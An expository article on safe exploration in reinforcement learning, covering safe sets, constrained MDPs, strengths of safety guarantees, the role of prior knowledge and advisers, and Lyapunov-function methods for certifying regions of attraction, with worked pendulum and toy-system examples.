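# Lyapunov Stability and Safe Reinforcement Learning: Learning a Control Policy Without Unsafe Exploration

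## What safe exploration means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts on a system, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. The method has produced strong players of chess and video games, where a bad move loses a few points. On a robot, a gas turbine or a car, a bad move can break the machine or injure somebody, and later improvement can't undo the harm. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can keep trying new actions on a real system while always meeting a stated safety requirement.

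### The agent, the system and the pendulum

The *state*, written x, is the set of quantities that describe the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The *action*, u, is whatever the agent can set, such as a steering angle. The *dynamics* are the rule f that gives the next state from the current state and action:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the action for each state; control engineers call it a controller. The agent receives a *reward* after each action and seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward. Most work discounts later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. If the dynamics are random, f gives a probability for each possible next state instead of a single next state. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

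The agent has to explore because it starts out knowing f only roughly or not at all. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes the action that looks best so far on most steps and a random action on the rest, say one step in ten. Other methods add a reward bonus for unfamiliar actions, which steers the agent towards the parts of the system it knows least about. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions". An agent using such a method learns that an action is bad only from the low reward that follows, when the machine may already be broken.

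Researchers have long tested control methods on pendulums, and the inverted pendulum shows the problem well. It is a rod with a hinge at its lower end, a weight on top, and a motor at the hinge that has to keep it upright. The state has two parts, the angle ψ from upright and the speed at which that angle changes; the action is the motor's torque u. In the version that Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, simulated, the motion obeys

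m l² ψ̈ = m g l sin ψ − λ ψ̇ + u

where m is the mass, l the length, g the strength of gravity and λ the friction; one dot marks a speed and two dots an acceleration. The first term on the right makes the trouble. Gravity turns the rod harder the further it leans, and the motor has a maximum torque, so beyond a certain angle the rod falls whatever the motor does. If the maximum is half of m g l, for instance, a rod at rest can recover only from angles below 30 degrees. A rod that is already swinging outwards is lost sooner. At 20 degrees and moving fast it still looks nearly upright, and no action can save it.

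### Safe at the end, or safe all along

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) defines safe exploration as requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. It also assumes that nobody can halt a trial once it has begun, so the agent cannot avoid danger by stopping just short of it. The term "safe reinforcement learning" is broader. García and Fernández define it by safety during learning "and/or" deployment, so a paper that uses the term may promise safety during learning or only once learning is over.

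An agent that learns in a simulator can let the pendulum fall repeatedly without damage, so only its final policy needs to be safe. Yang and colleagues argue that accurate simulators are rare for robots and cars, and that even after training in a simulator, there is uncertainty when a policy continues learning on the real machine.

The two standards can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a pendulum that starts out hanging down, with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to bring it upright. One agent could only choose between two controllers that both keep adding energy to the swing, which guarantees success. Another had cruder controllers and no guarantee. By the end of training, the unrestricted agent was faster, taking 18.7 seconds per test trial against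 21.0 for the restricted one. Over the first ten learning trials, however, it averaged 317 seconds against 25.4, and in roughly one trial in nine it ran out of time. A slow swing does no damage, so the experiment measures reliability more than harm, but it shows a typical trade-off in which restrictions that make early behaviour acceptable can reduce performance later.

Perkins and Barto used Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory for proving that a system settles down, to obtain guarantees that hold for almost any learning algorithm. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, formally defined the problem with industrial plants in mind and proposed that the agent keep a *backup policy*, a safe policy it can switch to when it reaches unfamiliar states. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, studied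 whether the agent can return from the states it visits. The 2015 survey by García and Fernández divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. In 2016 safe exploration appeared on a short list of practical research problems in AI safety, along with problems such as robustness when conditions change. More recent surveys classify methods by the form of the safety requirement. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, adopt an existing division into instantaneous constraints, which apply at each step, and cumulative constraints, which limit a total over the run.

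### Four requirements

The simplest safety requirement applies at every instant. The designer specifies a set of unsafe states, and the system is safe if no trajectory from its permitted starting states ever enters that set. For the pendulum, the unsafe set might be every state in which the rod leans more than 30 degrees.

Avoiding the unsafe set requires foresight, because a system can reach a point where it can no longer be kept out well before it enters. Hans and colleagues call a state *supercritical* if no policy that starts there can guarantee to avoid damage. Their test system is a simplified gas turbine with two quantities, fuel and "humming", a vibration in the combustion chamber that can wreck the turbine. The agent can change the fuel level by 0.05 per step, and the humming at each step is roughly its previous value times twice the new fuel level. Damage means a reward below −1.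 Arriving at a fuel level of 0.95 and humming of 1 gives a reward of about 3.6, close to the highest available, so an agent that judged safety by the current reward would treat this state as safe. But if the agent then cuts the fuel at every step, their equations give humming of 1.8, 3.1, 4.9, 7.3 and 10.3, and on the fifth step the reward drops to about −2.2. Other choices make the humming grow faster, so no policy can avoid damage from this state.

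The agent therefore needs a *safe set*, which contains the states from which the system is known to be able to stay safe forever. A set is *forward invariant* under a policy if the system never leaves the set once inside it while following that policy. Much of the mathematics of safe exploration consists of finding such sets and proving that they are forward invariant.

A budget suits harm that comes in amounts. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose total energy use must not exceed what the battery holds before it reaches a charging station. No single burst of acceleration is forbidden; the sum is what counts. The standard formal version is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which is an MDP with a second quantity, the cost c, alongside the reward. The agent maximises expected total reward subject to

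E[ c(0) + γ c(1) + γ² c(2) + … ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over all the ways a run can go and d is the budget. Many algorithms for safe reinforcement learning solve problems of this form. It can also express the pendulum's falls, with a cost of 1 for each fall, but a budget of 0.1 then permits one fall in every ten runs on average (leaving the discount aside).

Control engineers more often ask for *stability*, which means that the system returns to a goal state after a disturbance. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' example, a self-driving car must be able to return to a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane, whatever the learning algorithm tries. A policy's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the policy brings the system to the goal without leaving that set. A pendulum that rocks forever between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right never enters the forbidden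 zone, but it is not stable because it never settles upright. A stable pendulum might still swing through an angle at which it hits somebody's hand before it returns upright, so a stability proof protects people only if the region it covers excludes such angles.

*Recoverability* drops the goal state and requires only that the agent can always get back. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift out of it. The theory behind most exploration algorithms assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, and so can eventually recover from any mistake. This assumption, called *ergodicity*, fails for most physical systems. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require that, if the agent is recalled at an unpredictable moment, a return policy exists that brings it home with at least a set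 probability. The same return policy has to work for all the dynamics the agent still considers possible. If the way back is either up or left, and the agent does not know which, going out is unsafe even though a way back certainly exists.

They tested the rule on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data and a limit of 5 degrees on upward slopes. The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing the uncertainty of its height map by 3,214 units of entropy. The explorer with a 98% return requirement reduced it by 7,680 units, and with a 70% requirement the reduction was 35,975. The return requirement helped exploration here because a trapped rover learns nothing further, but the stricter requirement limited how much the rover learned. The Mars result comes from a single stretch of ground, though the safety requirement also increased the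 explored share of randomly generated grid worlds.

### Three strengths of promise

Each of these requirements can come with a weaker or stronger guarantee, and papers that use the word "safe" differ as much in the strength of the guarantee as in the requirement.

The weakest of the three common forms is a guarantee in expectation, which the CMDP formula above gives. The average over many runs stays within the limit, but single runs may go far beyond it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run does exactly 5 units of damage. If only the average must stay at 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. One run in six then does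 no damage, about a third do 6 units or more, and about one in forty does 20 or more. Both policies earn the same average reward. Limiting the average may be appropriate for wear on a gearbox, but it is plainly not appropriate for collisions with people.

A promise *with high probability over the whole run* limits the chance that anything goes wrong at all:

P( x(t) is in the safe set for every t from 0 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ

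where δ is a small number such as 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a suitable expected-cost limit can imply this condition, but that the two are not equivalent. One can see why by charging a cost of 1 for each step outside the safe set. If the expected total, without discounting, is at most δ, the chance of ever leaving is at most δ too. The reverse fails: a policy that leaves the set in 1% of runs and then stays outside for 100 steps meets the probability condition at δ = 0.01, while its expected cost is 1.

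The probability in a safety guarantee can also describe either random noise or uncertainty about the dynamics. In a noisy system, the longer the system runs, the more chances there are for noise to cause a failure. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume dynamics without noise, and their δ describes uncertainty about the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the statistical model's error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere. The guarantee then holds at every step, however long the pendulum runs, but it no longer applies if the true dynamics fall outside the error bars anywhere.

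The strongest guarantee is that the system always stays safe. Perkins and Barto distinguish "for certain", which covers every possible trajectory, from "with probability 1", which allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the second version to budgets, so that the total cost of a run must stay within the limit with probability 1, not just on average. Yang and colleagues use the "for certain" version. Their model gives a set of possible next states for each action, and an action is acceptable only if every state in that set, however unlikely, is safe.

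Such guarantees are not always possible. In a second experiment, Perkins and Barto disturbed the pendulum's position with Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit on its size, so no controller can keep that pendulum near upright forever. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise consider certainty of return too strict for most environments, because some very unlikely sequence of events can nearly always break the system. A guarantee that a system will always stay safe therefore requires a bound on the disturbances, which someone has to supply.

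A guarantee of safety at each step is weaker than one with the same probability for a whole run, a difference that is easy to miss in a paper's list of guarantees. If a method is safe with probability 99.9% at each step, and the risks are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A 99% chance for the whole run would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per step. Real failures are seldom independent, and if they cluster in a few runs, more of the other runs will be free of failure. Without knowing how they cluster, we can only bound the chance of a failure during the run by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the per-step figure gives no guarantee for the run.

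A theorem's guarantee can also fail to cover the experiment published with it. The safety theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues covers all relevant states jointly, with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires error bars so wide that learning would have taken too much data, so the team fixed them at a narrower width for the pendulum experiment. The narrower error bars justify a high-probability claim about each state separately, but not about all states jointly. The simulated pendulum never fell during learning, which is good evidence about that pendulum, but the joint guarantee did not cover the run.

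## Why some knowledge must come before exploration

An agent that knows only what it has observed cannot be sure that an untried action is safe. However much data it has, two different systems can fit all of it and still respond differently to that action, and one of those responses may be unsafe.

### Two systems that fit the same data

Suppose the state is a single number x, the action u can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, and the system breaks if x goes above 1 or below −1. System A follows one equation everywhere:

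x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

System B follows the same equation while |x| ≤ 0.5. Beyond that, an extra push equal to ten times the distance past 0.5 drives the state further from zero. An agent that has tried every action at every state between −0.5 and 0.5 has the same data on either system.

At x = 0.5 the agent considers u = 0.1, which takes either system to 0.6. System A returns easily from there. In system B the push at 0.6 is 1.0, so even the strongest action back towards zero gives 0.6 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.4, and the system breaks. Neither more data from the middle nor a better algorithm would help, because both systems produce identical records there. The agent could stay within 0.5 forever, which is safe in both systems, but then it would learn nothing new. Even that option requires somebody to have known the middle was safe before the agent took its first action there.

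Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two environments in which an agent has only two actions. In the first, one action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other sends the agent into a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the actions swap roles. The agent must choose before it has any data, so any rule it uses will lead it into the trap on the first step with probability at least one half in at least one of the environments. Learning theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming ergodicity, which rules out traps, or by dividing time into episodes and treating the damage from earlier episodes as given. Kosoy points out that, under the episodic approach, an algorithm can fall into a trap and still count as a successful learner.

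### Agents that must succeed in every environment

Traps are a problem even for careful algorithms. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a very general kind of learner, the asymptotically optimal agent, is bound to be destroyed or incapacitated. The paper considers every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including environments that never reset and never repeat a state. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every one of these environments, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from wherever the agent then is. By this standard, even an agent stuck in a state that gives no reward is optimal, because no agent could do better from there.

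The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward from then on. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer harm itself.

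For the proof, suppose the agent has tried some dangerous manoeuvre n − 1 times and then gives it up for good. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the nth try. The agent must do well there too, which it can't do without making the nth try. So it must keep trying everything forever. If each try of the manoeuvre destroys the agent with probability at least ε, it survives k tries with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. At ε = 0.01, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%.

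The result concerns the infinite long run and does not predict when the disaster will happen. It also applies only to an agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior probability for each environment and maximises expected reward, can avoid the theorem by ceasing to explore. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 afterwards. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it estimates a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever give a reward, and stops trying it. That estimate depends on the agent's prior, so the agent has avoided the theorem by using prior knowledge, and with a bad prior it could stop exploring too early or too late.

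### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's return requirement also depends on prior knowledge, in the form of a belief over possible dynamics. They allow beliefs about different states to be correlated, which they say safe exploration usually requires. If each state's dynamics were independent of the others', the agent could learn nothing about a state before visiting it.

Their counter-examples show why simpler definitions fail. One might mark some actions as safe and forbid the rest, but the same action in the same state can belong to a safe policy and to an unsafe one. A small risk may be acceptable once, whereas an agent that takes it indefinitely will eventually lose. (A safe set in the strict sense avoids the difficulty because it permits no risk at all.)

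Another shortcut is to plan with the average of all the dynamics the agent considers possible. In one grid world, the only way home from a certain square crosses terrain the agent has not seen. The terrain is equally likely to have any of five heights, one of which blocks the path, so the true chance of getting home is 0.8. In the averaged model, each attempt to cross has an independent 0.8 chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home, even though a blocked path would actually stay blocked. On the simulated Mars terrain, requiring a 98% chance of return under the averaged dynamics worked as badly as having no requirement.

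The correct requirement is hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows. In their proof, they build a map on which the way home passes through a series of barriers, each with three gates. Hidden switches control which gates are open, and one switch can control gates in several barriers. Deciding whether any setting of the switches lets the agent through amounts to solving 3SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be hard.

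They therefore use a cautious estimate. The planner takes the averaged dynamics and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain step. For a crossing with success probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). In the example, this is 0.32 per attempt, and a crossing takes 1.25 attempts on average under the averaged model, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 0.6. The estimate doubles the true risk of 0.2, but the team proves that such an estimate never overstates the chance of return. Planning one step on the Mars grid took about 5.9 seconds with a 98% requirement and 1.6 seconds with none.

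*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) has a stricter rule for return. Its algorithm admits a state only if a path leads from it back to the starting safe set entirely through states that have already passed the safety test.

### How a safe set grows

Yang and colleagues leave probabilities out, which makes the role of prior knowledge easier to see. They call their list of possible next states an *uncertain model*, and it is *well-calibrated* if the true next state is always on the list. A *feasible zone* is a safe set made up of state-action pairs. It has to meet two conditions:

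- every state in the zone satisfies the safety constraint;
- for every pair in the zone, each next state on the model's list is a state for which the zone contains at least one action.

An agent that stays in the zone therefore always has a permitted action, whichever listed outcome occurs. The union of two feasible zones is also a feasible zone, so each model has a largest feasible zone.

That largest zone, Z, can grow only if something allows data from inside it to rule out outcomes for pairs outside it. Suppose that after more data the agent revises its model and finds a larger zone, consisting of Z and some extra pairs. Under the revised model, the extra pairs lead only to states in the larger zone. If the old model had listed no other outcomes for those pairs, the larger zone would already have met both conditions, and Z would not have been the largest. So the revision must have removed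 a possible outcome for at least one pair outside Z, even though the agent made all its measurements inside Z.

Yang and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant L. If two state-action pairs lie a distance d apart, their next states can lie at most L × d apart. The algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, repeats three steps:

1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model. For each pair, the program works out how soon the system could break if the agent acts as well as it can and every outcome is the worst on the list. The pairs for which the answer is "never" form the zone.
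2. Try every pair in the zone, and replace its list of outcomes with the one that occurred.
3. Outside the zone, delete every outcome that would require the dynamics to change faster than L allows.

Exploration has reached its "equilibrium" when neither the zone nor the model changes any more. Deleting every impossible outcome in step 3 is NP-hard, so the program compares outcomes two pairs at a time and misses some deletions. This makes the zone smaller than it might be, but not less safe.

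Suppose the designer knows that, on system A, L is at most 2 for any fixed action. The agent has seen that u = −0.2 takes 0.5 to 0.3. At 0.7, the same action must lead to a state within 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of 0.3, so no higher than 0.7. The agent can therefore hold any state up to 0.7, and the bound rules out system B, where L is 11 beyond 0.5. If trials can start anywhere in the zone, as Yang and colleagues assume, measurements up to 0.7 extend the zone to 0.9, and a third round extends it to the limit at 1. If the designer had known only that L is at most 11, each round would have extended the zone by 0.02, and the agent would have needed 25 rounds.

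The experiments measure the final zone as a share of the largest zone possible with perfect knowledge. The simplest system is a double integrator, in which the action changes the speed and the speed changes the position, both in whole numbers. The starting model was exact in a small patch around the rest point. Elsewhere, it listed every state within a distance of 2 from the true outcome as possible. After 8 rounds, the agent had found 100% of the largest zone. The model still listed an average of 5.6 wrong outcomes per state-action pair outside the zone, so exploration can finish without a complete model.

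Widening the starting lists from a distance of 2 to 10 raised the number of rounds to 11, but the agent still found the whole zone. Other changes stopped exploration early. When the team shrank the exact patch to the rest point alone, exploration ended after one round with 0.04% of the zone. The true L is 1.73. With an assumed value of 1.90 the agent needed 10 rounds, but with 2.00 it stalled at 1.08%. The grid probably explains the sudden drop. States differ by whole numbers, so at L = 2 the model has to allow for neighbouring states whose outcomes lie two squares apart.

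A pendulum confined to within half a radian of its rest position reached 52.05% after 14 rounds, but only 10.10% when the starting lists were slightly longer. The third system, a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle, reached 95.78% in 10 rounds without any exactly known patch. The agent never violated a constraint in these experiments, but the team built each starting model around the true dynamics and added no noise, so the guarantee's assumptions held by design. The results therefore show how far exploration gets when the prior knowledge is correct.

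### Does the knowledge have to be smoothness?

Yang and colleagues conclude that a zone can grow only if the dynamics have "some form of continuity". They prove only that data from inside the zone must rule out outcomes outside it, and they argue informally that this requires continuity.

Continuity alone is not enough for safe exploration. System B is continuous and still destroys the agent. On system A, the numerical upper limit of 2 on L helped.

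Continuity is not necessary either. Suppose the designer knows that the system obeys x(t+1) = θ r(x(t)) + u(t), where r rounds x to the nearest tenth and only θ is unknown. These dynamics jump at 0.05, 0.15 and so on, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Yet the designer can calculate θ from a single measurement at x = 0.3 and then predict the system's behaviour everywhere. A known equation with unknown parameters can therefore substitute for smoothness, as can a short list of candidate systems. The Mars rover had another source of information, since it could measure the height of ground it had not reached.

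A known equation is a stronger assumption than a smoothness bound, and it can fail badly. If a designer assumed x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) for system B, a = 1 and b = 1 would fit every measurement from the middle perfectly. The designer would then use the fitted equation to certify every state up to 1 as safe.

### What the designer has to supply

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed". Its own guarantee assumes Gaussian noise, an approximate model with a known limit on its error, smoothness, and at least one starting policy that stays within the cost budget, with some margin, for all the dynamics the model allows. Most methods for safe exploration need some combination of the following.

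| Prior knowledge | What it buys | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe starting policy | Harmless first data, and often a backup policy for later | The system may fail on the first trial, or just when the agent falls back on the policy |
| Safe starting set | A region to explore at once and to expand from | Too large, and the agent can fail inside it; too small, and exploration may never get going |
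| Smoothness bound | Conclusions about untried actions near tried ones | Too high, and exploration slows or stalls; too low, and the agent may accept a fatal action |
| Noise bound | A margin wide enough for every disturbance | A larger disturbance can push the system out of its safe set |
| Approximate model with an error limit | Fewer possible outcomes before the first action | If the true outcome lies outside the limit, the guarantee lapses |
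| Adviser | Safe actions in situations that nobody has described in advance | The agent learns to treat the adviser's fatal mistakes as safe |

Excessive caution is easier to notice, because the agent stops improving, while excessive confidence may go unnoticed until something breaks. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value of L and lowering it until exploration makes progress, but never below the true value. Following this advice requires knowing the true value. They also suggest estimating L from the steepest changes in existing data. In system B, all the safe data would give an estimate near 1, but the true value is 11. A bound from physics, such as a known range for a robot's mass and friction, seems a better basis because it does not depend on where the data came from.

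Yang and colleagues note that an approximate model keeps the agent safe even when its list of possible outcomes omits the true one, as long as the worst outcome on the list is at least as dangerous. A crude but pessimistic model may therefore protect a system better than an accurate one with narrow error limits. Statistical models such as Gaussian processes set their error limits from data, but this requires a smoothness assumption.

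### Learning with an adviser

People often know which actions are dangerous but cannot write that knowledge down. Kosoy proposes using an adviser to give the agent this knowledge. At each step, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the adviser and observes the result.

The adviser needs only modest skill, but it must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take an optimal action with at least some small probability ε. Always delegating to the adviser would be safe but could perform poorly, because the adviser may rarely choose well.

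The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the dynamics and the adviser's habits. It picks one at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a fixed interval. Before every action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under all the other hypotheses still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the adviser. After each step, the agent updates the probabilities and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. The probability that it drops the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), which is about 10% for 100 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001.

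Kosoy proves that as the planning horizon grows, the share of reward lost shrinks towards zero and the agent asks for help less and less often. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the bound on the loss is ten times smaller and the number of requests grows only about tenfold. But the bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by 1,000. Unless the theorem's unspecified constant is small, the horizon would then have to exceed a trillion steps before the bound on the share of reward lost fell below 100%. The result shows that an adviser can make learning possible among traps, but it does not give a practical algorithm for a robot.

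Cohen and colleagues extend the idea to their much wider class of environments. Their agent, Mentee, lets a mentor explore for it and defers more often when it expects to learn more by deferring. In the long run, it provably earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and its rate of deferral falls to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more than its mentor. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee survival, because Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts alone on a mistaken belief.

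In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model an agent that can ask a mentor for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole run. They show that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless, the agent can come close to the mentor's safety while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

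In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone if the current state is close to one in which it has already asked a relevant question, and otherwise asks its mentor. It learns only from the mentor's answers, because nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one occurred. The rule for asking makes sense only if similar states call for similar actions, so an agent with a mentor may still need a smoothness assumption, but about the mentor's choices instead of the dynamics.

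## Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

Even a designer who knows the dynamics completely may be unable to tell which starting states are safe under a given policy. Simulation is not enough to prove safety, because each run follows one starting state for a limited time and the proof must cover a whole set of states forever. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method that needs no simulation. The designer picks a function that assigns every state a number, zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and checks that the number falls at each step, which is enough to prove where the system ends up.

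### The theorem and its proof

Under a fixed policy, the current state determines the next one: x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). An *equilibrium* is a state where the system remains if it starts exactly there. The goal has to be an equilibrium, and measuring all states relative to it puts it at x = 0. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give the standard definitions:

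- An equilibrium is *stable* if for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of it always stays within ε.
- It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, a system that starts close enough converges to it.

A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable, because a small push causes a swing that stays small, though it never stops. With friction, the pendulum is asymptotically stable, because the swing also dies out. Neither definition specifies how close to equilibrium the system must start, so for safety we also need the region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the system converges to equilibrium.

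Let v be a continuous function with v(0) = 0 and v(x) > 0 everywhere else. Its level set V(c) contains all states where v(x) ≤ c. Suppose that V(c) is bounded, that the dynamics and the policy are continuous, and that

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x) for every x in V(c) except 0.

Then a system that starts in V(c) stays there forever and converges to 0, so V(c) lies inside the region of attraction. The proof takes four steps:

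1. If v is at most c now, it is at most c after the next step, because it only falls. The next state is therefore also in V(c), and so is every later one.
2. The values of v along the trajectory keep falling but can't go below zero, so they approach some limit b ≥ 0.
3. Suppose b were positive. All the states on the trajectory would then lie where v is between b and c. This set is closed and bounded and does not contain 0, so the drop in v per step has a smallest value m > 0 on it. After more than c/m steps, v would be negative, which is impossible. So b = 0.
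4. Outside any small ball around 0, v has a positive minimum on V(c). Once v has fallen below that minimum, the state must be inside the ball and stay there. This holds for every ball, however small, so the state converges to 0.

The level set has to be bounded because v could otherwise keep decreasing while the state went to infinity. The decrease also has to hold throughout the level set, not only near its boundary, because a system that moves in discrete steps can jump over the boundary from deep inside. In continuous time, a trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so checking the boundary is enough to prove that it stays inside.

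### A worked example

Take a system with a single number as its state, whose policy is already part of the equation:

f(x) = 0.9x + 0.1x³

Let v(x) = x². After one step, v is x²(0.9 + 0.1x²)². For nonzero x, this is less than x² exactly when 0.9 + 0.1x² is below 1, so v decreases exactly when 0 < |x| < 1. A state of 0.9 moves to 0.883, and v falls from 0.81 to 0.78. A state of 1.1 moves to 1.123, and v rises. The state grows slowly at first, but it reaches 2.8 after ten steps and about 330 after thirteen. The points 1 and −1 are equilibria, but any outward push moves the state away from them.

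For any c below 1, the level set is the interval from −√c to √c, and the theorem applies to it. These intervals cover every state between −1 and 1, which is the whole region of attraction. In *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) finds the same region for the continuous-time version, ẋ = −x + x³, which the equation above discretizes with a time step of 0.1.

A less suitable v would certify fewer states. Suppose v(x) is x² for negative x and 4x² for positive x. This v still falls everywhere between −1 and 1, since the state never changes sign. But a level set that reaches 0.9 on the right also reaches −1.8 on the left, where v rises, so the theorem can certify only the states between −1 and 0.5. A system starting at 0.9 still converges, so states outside the certified set may be safe.

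### Finding a Lyapunov function for a known system

For mechanical systems, the first candidate is energy. A hanging pendulum with friction λ, at angle θ from straight down, has energy

E = ½ m l² θ̇² + m g l (1 − cos θ)

and loses it at the rate λθ̇². The loss is zero for an instant at the end of each swing, when the speed is zero, so the energy doesn't fall strictly everywhere. A result called LaSalle's principle covers this case. If v never rises on a bounded level set, the state converges to the largest invariant set on which v stays constant. The pendulum can't remain at the end of a swing, so it has to come to rest, and if it starts with less energy than it would have standing upright, the only place it can rest is at the bottom.

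Energy works less well for the upright pendulum, which is at a peak of potential energy. Tedrake's example, a pole on a moving cart, uses ½(E − E*)² instead, where E* is the energy of the pole at rest upright. One controller reduces this function, but the function reaches zero whenever the pole's energy is E*, even if the pole is still swinging. A second controller has to take over near the top and hold the pole upright.

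That second controller usually comes from a linear model. Close to the goal, a smooth system behaves almost like x(t+1) = A x(t), where the matrix A contains the slopes of the dynamics at the goal. The designer chooses a positive definite matrix Q, meaning that xᵀQx is positive for every x except 0, and solves

AᵀPA − P = −Q

for P. Then v(x) = xᵀPx falls by exactly xᵀQx at each step of the linear system. A positive definite solution exists whenever the eigenvalues of A are all smaller than 1 in absolute value, which is also the condition for the linear system to converge. In the cubic example, A is 0.9, and Q = 1 gives P = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. This function has the same level sets as x².

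Bof and colleagues prove that the linear model's Lyapunov function v also decreases along trajectories of the true nonlinear system near the goal, because the linear model's error shrinks faster than the distance to the goal. The proof does not give the size of this region, so the designer has to use the full dynamics to find the largest usable level set of v.

If the dynamics and v are polynomials, a computer can do this by sum-of-squares programming. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is hard in general, but a polynomial written as a sum of squares plainly never is, and searching for such a form is a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. In the cubic example, the drop in v is

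x² − f(x)² = (1 − x²)(0.19x² + 0.01x⁴)

The second factor is a sum of squares, so v can't rise at any state in the interval where x² is at most 1.

Some programs only check a function the designer supplies, as in *A numerical Koopman-based framework to estimate regions of attraction* (2026). Others also search for the coefficients of v, as in *Estimating the Region of Attraction Using Polynomial Optimization* (2017). In *LQR-Trees*, Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009) combined many local linear controllers into one policy for a much larger part of the state space. They used sums of squares to verify a region for each controller.

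The technique is hard to apply to large systems because the computation grows with both the number of states and the degree of the polynomials. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 70 coefficients with four states and 10,626 with twenty. *Sequential sum-of-squares programming for analysis of nonlinear systems* (2022) applied the technique to aircraft models with two and four states. Partly because of this growth in computation, researchers also represent Lyapunov functions by neural networks, which then need their own checks.

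Bof and colleagues also prove a converse theorem, that a smooth system has a Lyapunov function if it returns to its goal exponentially fast from nearby states. They construct the function by adding up the squared distances from the goal over a number of future steps. If a search for a Lyapunov function near the goal of such a system fails, a function exists but the search missed it.

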